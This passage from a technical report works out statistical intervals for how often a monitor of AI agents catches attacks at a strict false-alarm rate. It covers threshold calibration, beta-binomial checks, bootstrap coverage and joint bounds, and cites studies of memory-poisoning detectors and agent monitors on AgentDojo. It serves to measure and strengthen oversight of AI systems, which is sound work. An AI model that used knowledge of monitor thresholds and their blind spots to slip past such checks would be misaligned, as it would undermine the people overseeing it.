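Multiplying both sides by α shows that the expected number of benign runs above the threshold must be 4/h², whatever the target. A margin of 25% requires 64 such runs, and a margin of 50% requires 16. The running example has about five, so the rule gives a margin of 89%, or a range of 0.1% to 1.9%. The rule is good enough for choosing a sample size, but the exact range is lopsided, from 0.33% to 2.04%, so the rule shouldn't replace the Beta distribution when reporting a result.

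Labelling the thresholds more carefully does not help much. Berlin's software labels each ranked score with an approximate median FPR, (r − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), instead of r/n. For a 0.1% target and 50,000 benign samples, this changes the label by about 0.6% in relative terms, while sampling error is about 28%.

### Why general bounds say so little

Some papers bound the threshold error with a concentration inequality, a general limit on how far a sample can differ from its population. These bounds are valid but can be far too loose for a strict alarm. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) studies a detector for malicious entries in an AI agent's long-term memory. The detector's threshold is the mean of the benign scores plus a multiple of their standard deviation, so the Beta distribution for ranked scores does not apply.

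Gowda bounds the probability that the FPR measured on fresh benign entries differs by more than ε from the FPR of the ideal threshold. The bound is the sum of two terms, and the term for calibration error is 2·exp(−Nε²/8), where N is the number of calibration samples. With N = 200 and ε equal to one percentage point, this term is about 2.0 (the paper prints 1.6). A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Reducing the term to 5% at the same ε would take about 295,000 calibration samples.

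A second result in the paper uses the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the gap between the sample and population distributions at every threshold at once. With 200 samples, the gap is at most 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence. Gowda concludes that a measured FPR of zero implies a true FPR of at most 9.6%. If the threshold is set at the largest of 200 benign scores, the exact bound on the true FPR is much lower, at 1.5%.

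The inequality is loose here because it uses the same margin at every rate, and that margin has to be wide enough for rates near 50%, where sampling error is about five times as large as at 1%. Unlike the exact bound for a single rank, it still holds if the developer chooses the threshold after looking at the scores.

Gowda's empirical claim rests on a better method. After fixing the threshold, Gowda scores 1,000 fresh benign entries, finds no false alarms and reports a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0% to 0.4% for the false-alarm rate. This method works however the developer chose the threshold, but it requires collecting more benign data.

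### False alarms on fresh benign runs

The developer can also use a fresh benign sample to check whether the calibration went as the theory predicts. Let b be the number of fresh runs and Y the number that raise an alarm. For a given threshold with FPR q, Y is binomial with b trials and probability q. Because q varies across calibration samples according to Beta(r, n − r + 1), Y has a beta-binomial distribution overall, which is wider than the binomial.

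Counting gives its formula directly. Mix the n calibration scores with the b fresh ones and sort them all. If the runs come from the same population and no scores tie, every arrangement of the two kinds is equally likely, and there are C(n + b, b) of them. For Y to equal y, exactly r − 1 calibration scores and y fresh scores must lie above the threshold, in any order, with everything else below it. Hence

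P(Y = y) = C(r + y − 1, y) · C(n − r + b − y, b − y) / C(n + b, b).

The average of Y is br/(n + 1). Its variance is (n + 1 + b)/(n + 2) times that of a binomial count with the same average, so it is nearly double the binomial variance when the calibration and fresh samples are the same size.

Suppose the developer in the running example scores 500 fresh benign runs. The expected count is five alarms, but anything from 0 to 12 is unremarkable. Eleven or more alarms would occur 5.8% of the time. A developer who assumed that the threshold's FPR was exactly 1% would put that probability at 1.3% and might look for a fault that doesn't exist. Thirteen or more alarms would be better grounds for suspecting a problem, such as a programming error or a difference between the fresh runs and the calibration runs.

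The same distribution is standard in conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give a model's predictions a guaranteed error rate. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives it for a finite test set. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends using it to find bugs by repeating the calibration and test many times and comparing the average result with the theoretical one. A clear mismatch probably means the code is wrong.

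The fresh sample size needed to make its own sampling error negligible depends on n, the number of calibration runs. With b fresh runs, the variance of the observed false-alarm rate is 1 + (n + 1)/b times the variance of the realised FPR. With 500 calibration runs, 50,000 fresh runs are enough to bring the excess down to 1%, though *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) suggests at least a million. That paper also traces the Beta distribution to work by Vovk in 2012, although Murphy used it in charts in 1948.

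The counting argument requires only that the data be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally probable, which is a weaker condition than independence. Marques F. (2023) proves the result under this condition in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, and finds the Beta distribution again as the fresh batch grows without limit. Gao requires independent runs for a certified threshold, which is compatible with this result because the two concern different rates. Runs that all share a hidden condition, such as coming from one customer, can be exchangeable without being independent. The Beta distribution then describes the false-alarm rate for that customer, while a certified threshold is supposed to hold for benign runs in general.

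Berlin's test on credit-card fraud shows how this helps in interpreting a good result. Berlin calibrated on 59,706 legitimate transactions with a target of 0.01%, and 13 of 139,315 fresh ones raised an alarm, a rate of 0.0093%, which is within about 7% of the target. But only about six calibration transactions lay beyond the threshold, so the beta-binomial distribution gives an expected count of 14 with a standard deviation of nearly 7. A repeat with new data could easily have produced 7 alarms or 21, so the close agreement is partly luck.

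## Theory of the combined error

An interval for claim B has to allow for the small attack sample and the estimated threshold at once.

### How the two errors add

Write R for ROC(α), T for the threshold estimated from the calibration sample, and R̂ for the fraction of attack runs that score above T. The total error is

R̂ − R = [R̂ − D(T)] + [D(T) − R].

R̂ − D(T) is the attack error. For any given threshold it averages zero, and its variance is the binomial one, D(T)(1 − D(T))/m. D(T) − R is the threshold error, and it depends only on the calibration sample. Since the attack error averages zero whatever the threshold is, the two errors are uncorrelated and their variances add exactly:

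Var(R̂) = E[D(T)(1 − D(T))]/m + Var(D(T)).

Two approximations turn this into a usable formula. In a large calibration sample T is close to t(α), so D(T) in the attack term can be replaced by R. For the threshold term, recall that the locked threshold has a realised FPR of Q, so its detection rate is ROC(Q). Close to α the ROC curve is nearly a straight line with some slope s, which gives

D(T) ≈ R + s(Q − α).

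The Beta distribution for Q has a variance of about α(1 − α)/n. Therefore

Var(R̂) ≈ R(1 − R)/m + s² · α(1 − α)/n.

In *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, Zhou and Qin (2003) credit this approach to Linnet (1987), who allowed for the extra variation without writing out the general formula. Zhou and Qin derive the formula in score units, by multiplying the variance of the estimated threshold by the square of the attack density at the threshold. The result is the same, because the slope of the ROC curve is the attack density divided by the benign density at the threshold. In *Nonparametric and semiparametric estimation of the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Hsieh and Turnbull (1996) derive large-sample theory for the entire estimated curve.

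The plug-in interval contains only the attack term. A better binomial interval doesn't help, because every attack run in the study faces the same estimated threshold. If that threshold is too low, all the runs become easier to detect together, so over repeated studies they do not behave like independent trials. Zhou and Qin tried an interval that adds about two successes and two failures to the data, and it still had poor coverage.

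### Why the slope is large at low false-positive rates

The slope s converts an error in the FPR into an error in the detection rate. If s is 10, a threshold whose true FPR is 0.1 percentage points too high has a detection rate about one percentage point too high.

A good monitor's ROC curve has to be steep near its left edge. If detection is 80% at a 1% FPR, the curve rises 80 points over the first 1% of the horizontal axis and the remaining 20 over the other 99%. Its average slope is 80 before that point and about 0.2 after it. If the curve flattens steadily from left to right, its slope at a 1% FPR is between these two values.

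A simple model gives a definite number. Suppose benign scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores are normal with mean μ and the same standard deviation. An FPR of 1% puts the threshold at 2.326, and 80% detection then requires μ = 3.168. Writing φ for the standard normal density, the slope is

s = φ(2.326 − 3.168)/φ(2.326) = 0.2800/0.02665 ≈ 10.5.

The scores themselves need not look normal. Hsieh and Turnbull study a "binormal" model, in which both distributions become normal after some unknown increasing transformation, which changes neither the ranks nor the ROC curve. The model fits the running example well. At average FPRs of 0.2%, 0.4%, 1% and 2.4%, it predicts detection rates of 61%, 70%, 80% and 88%, and the measured rates are 62.5%, 70%, 80% and 87.5%.

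For the same monitor, the ROC curve has a slope of only 0.4 at a 10% FPR, where the detection rate is 97%, but a slope of 118 at a 0.1% FPR, where the detection rate is 53%. Medical studies often fix the FPR at 10% or 20%, where threshold error can be a minor correction, but a strict alarm operates where the curve is steep.

When targets are rare, the best threshold also lies on a steeper part of the ROC curve. In a screening example from a National Academies appendix, the best threshold is the point where the slope equals (0.99 × 0.05)/(0.01 × 0.5) = 9.9, which is the odds against the condition (99 to 1) multiplied by a cost ratio of one to ten. This threshold has a sensitivity of 42% and an FPR of 1%. If the condition were ten times rarer and the costs stayed the same, the best slope would be about 100.

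The slope depends on the relative spread of attack and benign scores as well as on the detection rate and FPR. For a monitor with 80% detection at 1% FPR, the slope would be 5.3 instead of 10.5 if attack scores were twice as spread out as benign ones, and 21 if they were half as spread out. Two monitors with the same reported detection rate and FPR can therefore have quite different threshold errors.

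A slope of 118 sounds alarming, but a stricter target also makes the error in the FPR smaller in absolute terms. For small α, the standard deviation of the threshold error is roughly

s√(α/n) = sα/√(nα),

where nα is the expected number of benign runs above the threshold. For a normal-model monitor with 80% detection, sα is about 10.5 percentage points at a 1% target and 8.3 at 0.1%. The threshold error is therefore about ten points divided by the square root of nα, or a little less, at either target.

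This also applies to large calibration samples. Yao and Juarez set a 0.1% target with 10,000 benign scores, so nα is only 10. Under the normal model, a monitor that detects 80% of attacks at an FPR of exactly 0.1% would detect between 74% and 84% over the central 95% range of the realised FPR.

### The running example

With m = 40 and R = 80%, the attack term is 0.16/40 = 0.0040, which corresponds to a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. With n = 500 and a slope of 10.5, the threshold term is about 0.0022, or 4.7 points. The combined standard error is 7.9 points. The table shows how the combined standard error changes with the size of the calibration sample. The last column gives the number of extra benign runs that would reduce the variance as much as one extra attack run.

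| Benign runs | Attack error (points) | Threshold error (points) | Combined standard error (points) | Benign runs equal to one attack run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 | 0.9 |
| 270 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 7 |
| 500 | 6.3 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 23 |
| 2,500 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 6.7 | 570 |

The two errors are equal at about 270 benign runs. For a monitor that detects 80% of attacks at a 0.1% FPR, they are equal at about 1,700. With 500 benign runs and a 1% target, the combined standard error is at least 4.7 points, however many attack runs the developer adds.

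Comparisons between two monitors can be more precise than these figures suggest if both score the same runs. *Optimal sampling ratios in comparative diagnostic trials* (Dong, Tang and Rosenberger, 2012) gives the variance of the difference between two detection rates at the same FPR. The formula subtracts one term for attacks that both monitors catch and another for false alarms that they share. Suppose each monitor detects 80% of attacks, and 75% of attacks trigger both. With 40 attack runs, the standard error in the difference from sampling attacks is 5.0 percentage points, compared with 8.9 if each monitor were tested on a separate set of 40.

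### Whether the next run should be benign or an attack

At the equal-error point of 270 benign runs, one more attack run reduces the combined error about as much as seven more benign runs would, because adding one run to a sample of 40 is a much larger proportional change than adding one to a sample of 270.

One extra attack run lowers the variance by about R(1 − R)/m², and one extra benign run lowers it by about s²α(1 − α)/n². If an attack run costs c times as much as a benign run, the best use of a fixed budget satisfies

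n/m = s · √(α(1 − α)/(R(1 − R))) · √c.

With c = 1, this is the ratio that Janes and Pepe (2006) derived for medical tests in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*. They point out that researchers commonly recruit equal numbers of cases and controls, which can be the best design for studying associations but generally isn't for measuring classification accuracy.

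In the normal model at 1% FPR, the formula gives 2.6√c benign runs per attack run, where c is the cost of an attack run divided by the cost of a benign run. If the two cost the same, an equal split needs about 20% more runs than the optimal split to reach the same standard error. The running example has 12.5 benign runs per attack run, which is optimal if an attack run costs about 23 times as much as a benign run. That ratio is plausible when people have to design each attack by hand. If attack runs cost less than that, the developer should collect more of them.

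The best ratio of attack runs to benign runs depends heavily on the slope. Izmirlian's documentation for *cc.ROC* describes an R function that computes the best number of controls per case, with a default slope of 1. Using that default in the formula for the running example gives four attack runs per benign run. A study with that mix would need 2.7 times as many runs as the best design.

The best ratio of cases to controls also depends on the study's aim. Dong and colleagues reconsidered a cancer study with 135 patients and 218 controls, which set out to compare two biomarkers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random case scores above a random control. From the first 60 people in each group, they estimated that the best design had 1.53 cases per control, whereas a strict alarm needs more controls than cases. Recruiting the remaining people to reach that ratio would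 have raised the power to detect a five-point difference from 43.8% to 50.9%.

They recommend this two-stage procedure in general, guessing the ratio, collecting part of the data, re-estimating the variances and then adjusting recruitment. They also show that, in large samples, the adjustment doesn't affect the final test's error rate. For a monitor with a 1% target, though, a pilot of 60 benign runs would be nearly useless, because on average fewer than one would lie above the true threshold.

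The formula can also give a benign sample size that is too small for the formula to be valid. With 40 attack runs and equal costs, it gives about 105 benign runs, of which only one is expected to score above the threshold. A developer should therefore first make the calibration sample large enough for the target FPR, then use the formula to divide the remaining budget.

### Where the formula breaks down

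When nα is about 1, the threshold is the largest benign score, and its realised FPR varies too much for a linear approximation to describe its effect on detection. With 100 benign runs and a 1% target, the central 95% range of the realised FPR is 0.025% to 3.6%. In the normal model, the true detection rate at the threshold then ranges from 38% to 91%, whereas the formula's threshold error of 10.5 points gives a range of about 60% to 100%. The exact range extends much further down than up because the ROC curve is steepest at low FPRs.

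If nα is below 1, no benign score is a suitable estimate of the threshold. For example, the largest of 50 benign scores has an average FPR of 2%, so a developer who used it for a 1% target would measure detection at twice the intended false-alarm rate on average. To estimate a stricter threshold, the developer would have to assume something about the shape of the benign distribution beyond the observed scores.

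At nα = 5, as in the running example, the approximation is tolerable. Averaging over the Beta distribution in the normal model gives a standard error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 7.9 from the formula. The estimate is also biased slightly downwards, averaging 78.7% instead of 80%.

That calculation assumes the slope is known, but the developer has to estimate it from the few scores near the threshold. Zhou and Qin warn that poor density estimates can greatly affect Linnet's interval. In the running example, detection rises by ten points between the second-largest and fifth-largest benign scores while the average FPR rises by 0.6 points, a slope of about 17. Between the fifth-largest and twelfth-largest, the slope is about 5. These two estimates give standard errors of 9.8 and 6.8 points from the same data.

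One response is to set a threshold only when enough benign runs lie beyond it. *IdeaLens* (2026) describes a detector for AI-generated ideas in long documents, and sets a threshold only if at least 25 false positives are expected in the calibration sample. Its 80,000 human-written documents allow FPR targets down to about 0.03%, and the 10,000 documents in a single format allow targets down to 0.25%. A minimum of 25 keeps the standard deviation of the realised FPR to at most about 20% of its target. In the normal model at 1% FPR, the threshold error is then about two points. The developer in the running example would need 2,500 benign runs to meet this rule.

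Training the monitor on the same runs used to evaluate it adds another error, which the formula omits. *Inference for ROC Curves Based on Estimated Predictive Indices* shows that this error generally still matters in large samples, and that evaluating on independent data makes the standard theory valid again. It also shows that intervals for a whole stretch of the ROC curve require the slope to stay between two fixed positive bounds, a condition that can fail at the extreme left of the curve.

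*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (Shi, Liu and Zhou, 2026) covers a harder case, in which the score comes from one labelled sample, the correct labels come from another, and the target population has no labels. The variance has a separate term for each of the three samples. Errors in the learned score matter mainly for cases near the threshold, where a small change can switch an alarm on or off, so the effective size of the sample used to learn the score is much smaller than its actual size.

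### An interval that does not need the slope

An interval for claim B can avoid estimating the slope by placing t(α) between two benign scores. Let S₍ₐ₎ be the a-th largest benign score and S₍b₎ the b-th largest, with a smaller than b. If

S₍b₎ ≤ t(α) ≤ S₍ₐ₎,

then detection at S₍ₐ₎ is at most ROC(α), and detection at S₍b₎ is at least ROC(α), because a higher threshold never detects more attacks. A lower confidence limit for detection at S₍ₐ₎ is therefore also a lower limit for ROC(α). Likewise, an upper limit for detection at S₍b₎ is an upper limit for ROC(α).

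The number of benign runs above t(α) is binomial with n trials and probability α, so the two ways the bracket can fail have known probabilities:

P(S₍ₐ₎ < t(α)) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ a − 1),
P(S₍b₎ > t(α)) = P(Binomial(n, α) ≥ b).

The two Clopper-Pearson limits can also fail. The interval is wrong only if at least one of these four failures occurs, so the probability that it is wrong is at most the sum of their probabilities. This bound doesn't require the failures to be independent, so it holds even though the developer uses the same attack runs for both limits.

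For 95% confidence, the developer can allow each failure a probability of 1.25%. With 500 benign runs and α = 1%, the bracket runs from the largest benign score (failure probability 0.66%) to the twelfth-largest (0.52%). The monitor catches 25 of 40 attacks at the higher threshold and 35 of 40 at the lower one. The one-sided 98.75% lower limit from 25/40 is 43.6%, and the corresponding upper limit from 35/40 is 96.5%.

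| Interval for ROC(1%) | Range | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in (Clopper-Pearson) | 64.4% to 90.9% | The locked threshold having an FPR of exactly 1% |
| Variance formula with slope 10.5 | 64.6% to 95.4% | A known slope and a normal approximation |
| Bracketing | 43.6% to 96.5% | Independent runs and continuous benign scores |

The bracketing interval is twice as wide as the plug-in interval. Most of the extra width at the lower end comes from replacing 32 detections with 25, and the stricter confidence level for each tail adds only about two percentage points. The bracket uses less than its error allowance, so the developer could give the rest to the two detection limits, but that narrows the interval only to 44.9% to 96.1%.

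The interval is also much more conservative than its stated confidence level. For its lower limit to be too high, the largest benign score would generally have to be below or very close to t(1%), and the attack runs in the same study would have to be unusually easy to detect. In the normal model, these two events coincide so rarely that the true coverage is well above 99%. Adding the four probabilities protects against the worst possible combination of ROC curve and sampling error, and most monitors are far from that case.

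A larger calibration sample removes much of the bracketing interval's extra width. With 5,000 benign runs, the bracket would run from roughly the 35th-largest score to the 67th-largest, with average FPRs of about 0.7% and 1.3%. The normal model predicts about 30 and 33 detections out of 40 at those thresholds, which would give an interval of 57% to 94%. With 500 runs, the bracketing interval is mainly useful for checking how much a narrower interval depends on its assumptions. For comparing monitors, the variance formula or a bootstrap that resamples both sets of runs would give a more realistic range, provided that enough benign runs lie above the threshold.

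If a monitor gives whole-number scores, t(1%) may not exist. For example, if 3% of benign runs receive the highest possible score, no threshold has an FPR of exactly 1%. Claim B then has no definite meaning unless the developer adopts a rule for interpolating or breaking ties at random.

### A joint bound for claim C

For claim C, the developer first sets the threshold at a rank among the benign scores that keeps the FPR at or below α with confidence 1 − δ₁. After fixing the threshold, the developer scores the attack runs and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit L on the detection rate with confidence 1 − δ₂.

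The proof follows from the order of the steps. Let A be the event that F(T) ≤ α, and let B be the event that L ≤ D(T). The calibration sample alone determines whether A occurs, and P(A) is at least 1 − δ₁. Given any calibration sample, the attack runs are still fresh, so B has a probability of at least 1 − δ₂. Hence

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B, given A) ≥ (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂).

If each error is allowed a probability of 2.5%, the joint confidence is at least 0.975² = 95.06%. In the running example, a threshold set at the second-largest benign score has a 4.0% chance of an FPR above 1%. This is more than the 2.5% allowed, so the threshold must be set at the largest score. At that threshold the monitor catches 25 of 40 attacks, which gives a lower confidence limit of 45.8% on the detection rate. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is at most 1% and the detection rate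 is at least 45.8%.

Dividing the error equally is wasteful because a threshold at the largest score has only a 0.66% chance of breaking the FPR limit, which leaves most of its 2.5% unused. Suppose the developer instead uses the second-largest score and allows 4.0% for it. The lower limit on the detection rate then needs a confidence of 0.95/0.9602, or about 98.9%. With 28 of 40 attacks detected, that limit is 50.7%, nearly five points higher than under the equal division at the same joint confidence. The developer has to choose the division before seeing the attack results, because trying both and reporting the better one would void the guarantee.

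The same bound also covers the lower side of claim B. If the locked threshold has an FPR of at most α, its detection rate is at most ROC(α), so L is a lower bound on ROC(α) whenever both parts of claim C hold. A developer who can certify claim C therefore doesn't need a separate lower limit for detection at exactly 1% FPR, provided the scores are continuous enough for that quantity to exist. Claim C is more robust than claim B because it remains valid with tied scores under the strict alarm rule.

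*Distribution-free confidence bounds for ROC curves* (1991) uses tolerance limits to build a two-sided rectangle like the one Macskassy and Provost describe. The documentation for MetaCPAN's *Statistics::ROC*, a package that implements the method, attributes it to R. A. Hilgers. The package computes the limits from the inverse incomplete beta function, which gives the same Beta quantiles as the Clopper-Pearson method.

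In the running example, such a rectangle describes the usual threshold accurately, but it can't support a 1% limit on false alarms because its FPR side extends to 2.04%. One-sided bounds suit claim C better because they use none of the error allowance for a lower limit on the FPR or an upper limit on the detection rate.

Gao follows the certification step in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. With 100 benign cases and a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, the threshold is the fifth-largest benign score, and the true false-alarm rate has a 2.4% chance of exceeding the limit. Gao applies the 80% detection standard to the observed rate. To claim a true rate of 80% under the joint bound, which allows a 2.5% chance of each error, a developer with 40 attack runs would have to catch at least 38 of them.

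Most of the gap between the measured 70% and the bound of 50.7% comes from the small attack sample. If the developer kept the second-largest benign score as the threshold and caught 112 of 160 attacks, which is also 70%, the bound would rise to about 61%. If the developer instead increased the benign sample from 500 to 5,000, the threshold could be less strict. Under the normal model, the monitor would then catch a predicted 31 of 40 attacks, and the bound would be about 59%. For this claim, adding 120 attack runs would therefore raise the bound slightly more than adding 4,500 benign runs.

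## Simulation studies: which intervals keep their promised coverage

Of the two intervals derived above for claim B, the one from the variance formula needs a slope that the developer must estimate from a handful of scores, and the bracketing interval is very wide. Medical statisticians have proposed several alternatives and tested them by simulation. The researcher chooses the two score distributions, which determine the true ROC(α), then draws many pairs of samples and counts how often the interval contains that value. With 1,000 pairs, a measured coverage near 95% is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

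### The two-sample bootstrap

Most of the alternatives use the bootstrap, which treats the observed samples as if they were the populations and draws new samples from them. Dowd and colleagues give the procedure for one point on the ROC curve. For a monitor, the steps are:

1. Draw n benign scores with replacement from the calibration sample.
2. Set a new threshold on them by the original rule, such as the fifth-largest score.
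3. Separately draw m attack scores with replacement from the attack sample.
4. Record the fraction of these attack scores above the new threshold.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times, and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded fractions.

This is the percentile bootstrap. If the developer skipped the first two steps and kept the original threshold, the result would be another plug-in interval. Drawing the two samples separately suits a study with n and m fixed in advance. Otherwise, Dowd and colleagues recommend resampling all the data together. Robin and colleagues find that 2,000 repetitions give a good estimate of the first significant digit of a limit, and 10,000 give a fair estimate of the second.

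In the running example, we can calculate where the resampled threshold falls without drawing any resamples. The fifth-largest score in a resample is at least as high as the original k-th largest exactly when five or more of the 500 draws come from the top k scores. The threshold therefore lies between the original second-largest and eleventh-largest scores in 98% of resamples. If detection rises smoothly between the thresholds in the example's table, the percentile interval for ROC(1%) is about 62.5% to 92.5%.

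### What ignoring the threshold error costs

Dowd and colleagues compared the percentile bootstrap with a plug-in interval, a Wilson interval computed at the estimated threshold. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each sample size, drawing cases and controls from two normal distributions 1.5 standard deviations apart. The table gives the coverage of their nominal 95% intervals. The "predicted" column is calculated from the variance formula.

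| FPR | True detection rate | Plug-in, 30 per group | Plug-in, 60 per group | Plug-in, predicted | Bootstrap, 30 per group | Bootstrap, 60 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% | 10% | 31% | 37% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
| 2.15% | 30% | 59% | 60% | 59% | 84% | 91% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 73% | 72% | 71% | 96% | 96% |
| 16.5% | 70% | 75% | 78% | 80% | 97% | 97% |
| 41.4% | 90% | 94% | 89% | 88% | 96% | 98% |

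The prediction works as follows. The plug-in interval is only wide enough for the attack error. If w is the attack term's share of the total variance, the coverage should be about

2Φ(1.96√w) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This comes within six points of the simulated coverage in every row except the first, although the samples are small. It also explains why doubling both samples hardly helped the plug-in interval. Both variance terms halve, so w stays the same.

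In the running example, w is 0.65 and the predicted coverage of a plug-in interval is 88%. If the developer collected 400 attack runs instead of 40 and kept the same 500 benign runs, w would fall to 0.15 and the predicted coverage to 56%.

### Why resampling fails in the tail

At an FPR of 0.27%, the bootstrap did no better than the plug-in interval. With 30 controls, any target FPR below 1/30 puts the threshold at the most extreme control value. The first two rows of the table therefore use the same threshold and give essentially the same interval in each data set. The measured detection rate averaged 31% in both rows, which is close to the true rate of 30% in one row but far above the true rate of 10% in the other. Coverage was therefore 84% where the true rate was 30%, and 30% where it was 10%.

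If the threshold is the largest benign score, bootstrap resampling can lower it but never raise it, because a resample contains only observed scores. A resample leaves out the largest benign score with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%.

For a strict false-alarm target, the true threshold often lies above every score in the calibration sample. With 500 benign runs, this happens in 61% of samples at a 0.1% target, but in only 0.7% at a 1% target. When this happens, every resampled threshold is too low, which makes detection look better than it is, and drawing more resamples doesn't help.

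A related problem arises when estimating how common a disease is using a blood test with very few false positives. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) simulates this with specificity estimated from either 371 or 3,324 people without the disease. The bootstrap's coverage could fall well short of 95% when specificity was high. For example, if the true specificity is 99.8%, a sample of 371 has a 48% chance of containing no false positives. Every resample then has none either, so the bootstrap treats the test's specificity as exactly 100%.

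### BCa, BTI and BTII

The bootstrap can also fail because of the attack sample. If the monitor catches all 40 attacks by a comfortable margin, it catches all 40 in every resample too, and the percentile interval shrinks to a single point at 100%. *On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (2024) cites a proof that any bootstrap interval for a proportion has a worst-case coverage of zero, whatever the sample size.

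Platt, Hanley and Yang (2000) proposed a more elaborate bootstrap for sensitivity at a fixed specificity, called BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated). It replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the percentiles

Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z))),

with z = −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. The bias correction z₀ depends on how many resampled values fall below the original estimate, and is zero if half of them do. The acceleration a allows for a standard error that changes with the true value. If both are zero, BCa reduces to the percentile bootstrap.

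Zhou and Qin took a simpler approach. They borrowed the idea of adding about two successes and two failures to the data, and used the bootstrap only to estimate the variance. With x detections out of m attacks, the adjusted detection rate is

R̃ = (x + z²/2)/(m + z²), with z = 1.96.

They recompute this rate in every resample, with a new threshold each time. Write V* for the variance of the resampled rates and R̄* for their average. Zhou and Qin's two intervals are then

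BTI: R̃ ± z√V*,
BTII: R̄* ± z√V*.

In the running example, the BTII interval is about 63% to 91%, almost the same as the plug-in Clopper-Pearson interval of 64.4% to 90.9%. The match is a coincidence of the sample sizes. Clopper-Pearson is wider than it needs to be for the sampling error in the attacks, and with 40 attacks the extra width makes up for ignoring the error in the estimated threshold. With 400 attacks and the same 500 benign runs, the BTII interval would be more than twice as wide as the plug-in interval.

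Zhou and Qin compared the intervals on simulated patients with specificity fixed at 80% or 90%. The table shows some of their results, including how often the lower limit was above the true detection rate. For a 95% interval this should happen 2.5% of the time.

| Patients per group | FPR | True detection rate | BCa coverage | BTII coverage | BCa lower limit too high | BTII lower limit too high |
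|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 93% | 71.3% | 92.6% | 24.1% | 0% |
| 20 | 10% | 95% | 61.6% | 78.4% | 37.0% | 0% |
| 20 | 10% | 80% | 89.7% | 94.5% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 95% | 86.5% | 96.0% | 9.3% | 2.3% |
| 50 | 10% | 80% | 94.2% | 94.9% | 1.5% | 3.7% |

BTII did clearly better than BCa in the small samples, and its intervals were shorter on average. BCa's errors there are particularly bad for a safety claim because, in the second row, its lower limit was above the true detection rate in more than a third of the simulated studies.

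The zeros for BTII are weak evidence that its lower limit is reliable. With 20 cases, R̃ cannot exceed 91.9% even if the test detects every case, so the lower limit can't be above a true rate of 93% or 95%. When the true rate is 80%, which is more typical of a monitor, BTII's total coverage is close to 95%, but its lower limit is too high nearly twice as often as it should be. A developer who quotes only the lower limit therefore can't assume that it has 97.5% confidence. Zhou and Qin call BTII unsatisfactory when the true sensitivity is 95% or more and the samples are small.

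The intervals were also tried on real data from dermatoscopy, the examination of skin lesions under magnification, with 21 melanoma patients and 51 patients with benign lesions. The estimated sensitivity at 90% specificity was 71%. BCa gave an interval of [100%, 100%], which doesn't contain the estimate, while BTII gave [28.5%, 93.4%]. On a second data set, of 60 patients with severe head injuries, all three methods gave roughly 42% to 83%, but given the dermatoscopy results, this is little assurance that they will agree on other data.

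*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares intervals for simple proportions, including a bootstrap with a similar correction that adds one or two artificial successes and the same number of failures.

### Intervals based on the score test

Later work has tried to improve on BTII by using the idea behind Wilson's interval, which tests each candidate detection rate using the variance that rate would imply. But the variance of an estimate of ROC(α) also depends on other unknowns, such as the densities of the scores near the threshold. One general solution is profiling, which fixes the detection rate at each candidate value in turn and sets the other unknowns to the values that best fit the data.

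*A better confidence interval for the sensitivity* (Shan, 2017) proposed two intervals based on a profile variance and found that they generally outperformed BTII over a wide range of simulated conditions. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Sensitivity Under Controlled Specificity in Medical Tests* (Parakati, 2017) tested two profiling methods that need no resampling. One gave very wide intervals with more coverage than necessary. The other performed much like BTII, though BTII seemed slightly better when the two groups differed in size, as they usually do for monitors.

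Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) extended Wilson's score interval to an estimated threshold. They also developed an exact bootstrap, which replaces random resampling with a direct calculation, similar to the earlier one for the threshold's rank in the running example. The method performed competitively in their simulations and also covers comparisons between two tests. However, all of these simulations were run by the methods' own proposers, and Parakati took the BTII results from Zhou and Qin's paper instead of rerunning the method. The evidence for preferring any of the newer intervals to BTII is therefore weaker than the evidence for preferring BTII to BCa or a plug-in interval.

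### Parameters held fixed during resampling

A bootstrap, like the plug-in interval, can wrongly treat an estimate as a known constant. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis*, study medical data in which some disease labels are wrong. Their model applies a Box-Cox transformation to the scores, with a power κ estimated from the data. They re-estimate κ in every resample and report that fixing it at its original estimate can cause "substantial undercoverage".

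When κ was re-estimated, coverage of their 95% intervals for the detection rate at a 20% FPR ranged from 93.8% to 96.7%, with 100 to 500 people per group. In their malaria example, the interval for κ runs from −0.80 to 0.55, which includes transformations from nearly a reciprocal to about a square root. Fixing κ at its estimate of 0.18 would ignore that uncertainty.

Holding a parameter fixed does more harm to coverage when the final estimate depends heavily on its value. In the simulations of disease prevalence, a bootstrap that fixed only the test's sensitivity had at least 95% coverage at every specificity, while versions that fixed the proportion of positive tests could give intervals that were too narrow. A monitor's threshold is about the worst thing to hold fixed because the ROC curve is steep at a low FPR. A developer who rescales or recalibrates scores using the same runs should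 also repeat that step in every resample.

### Smoothed and binormal curves

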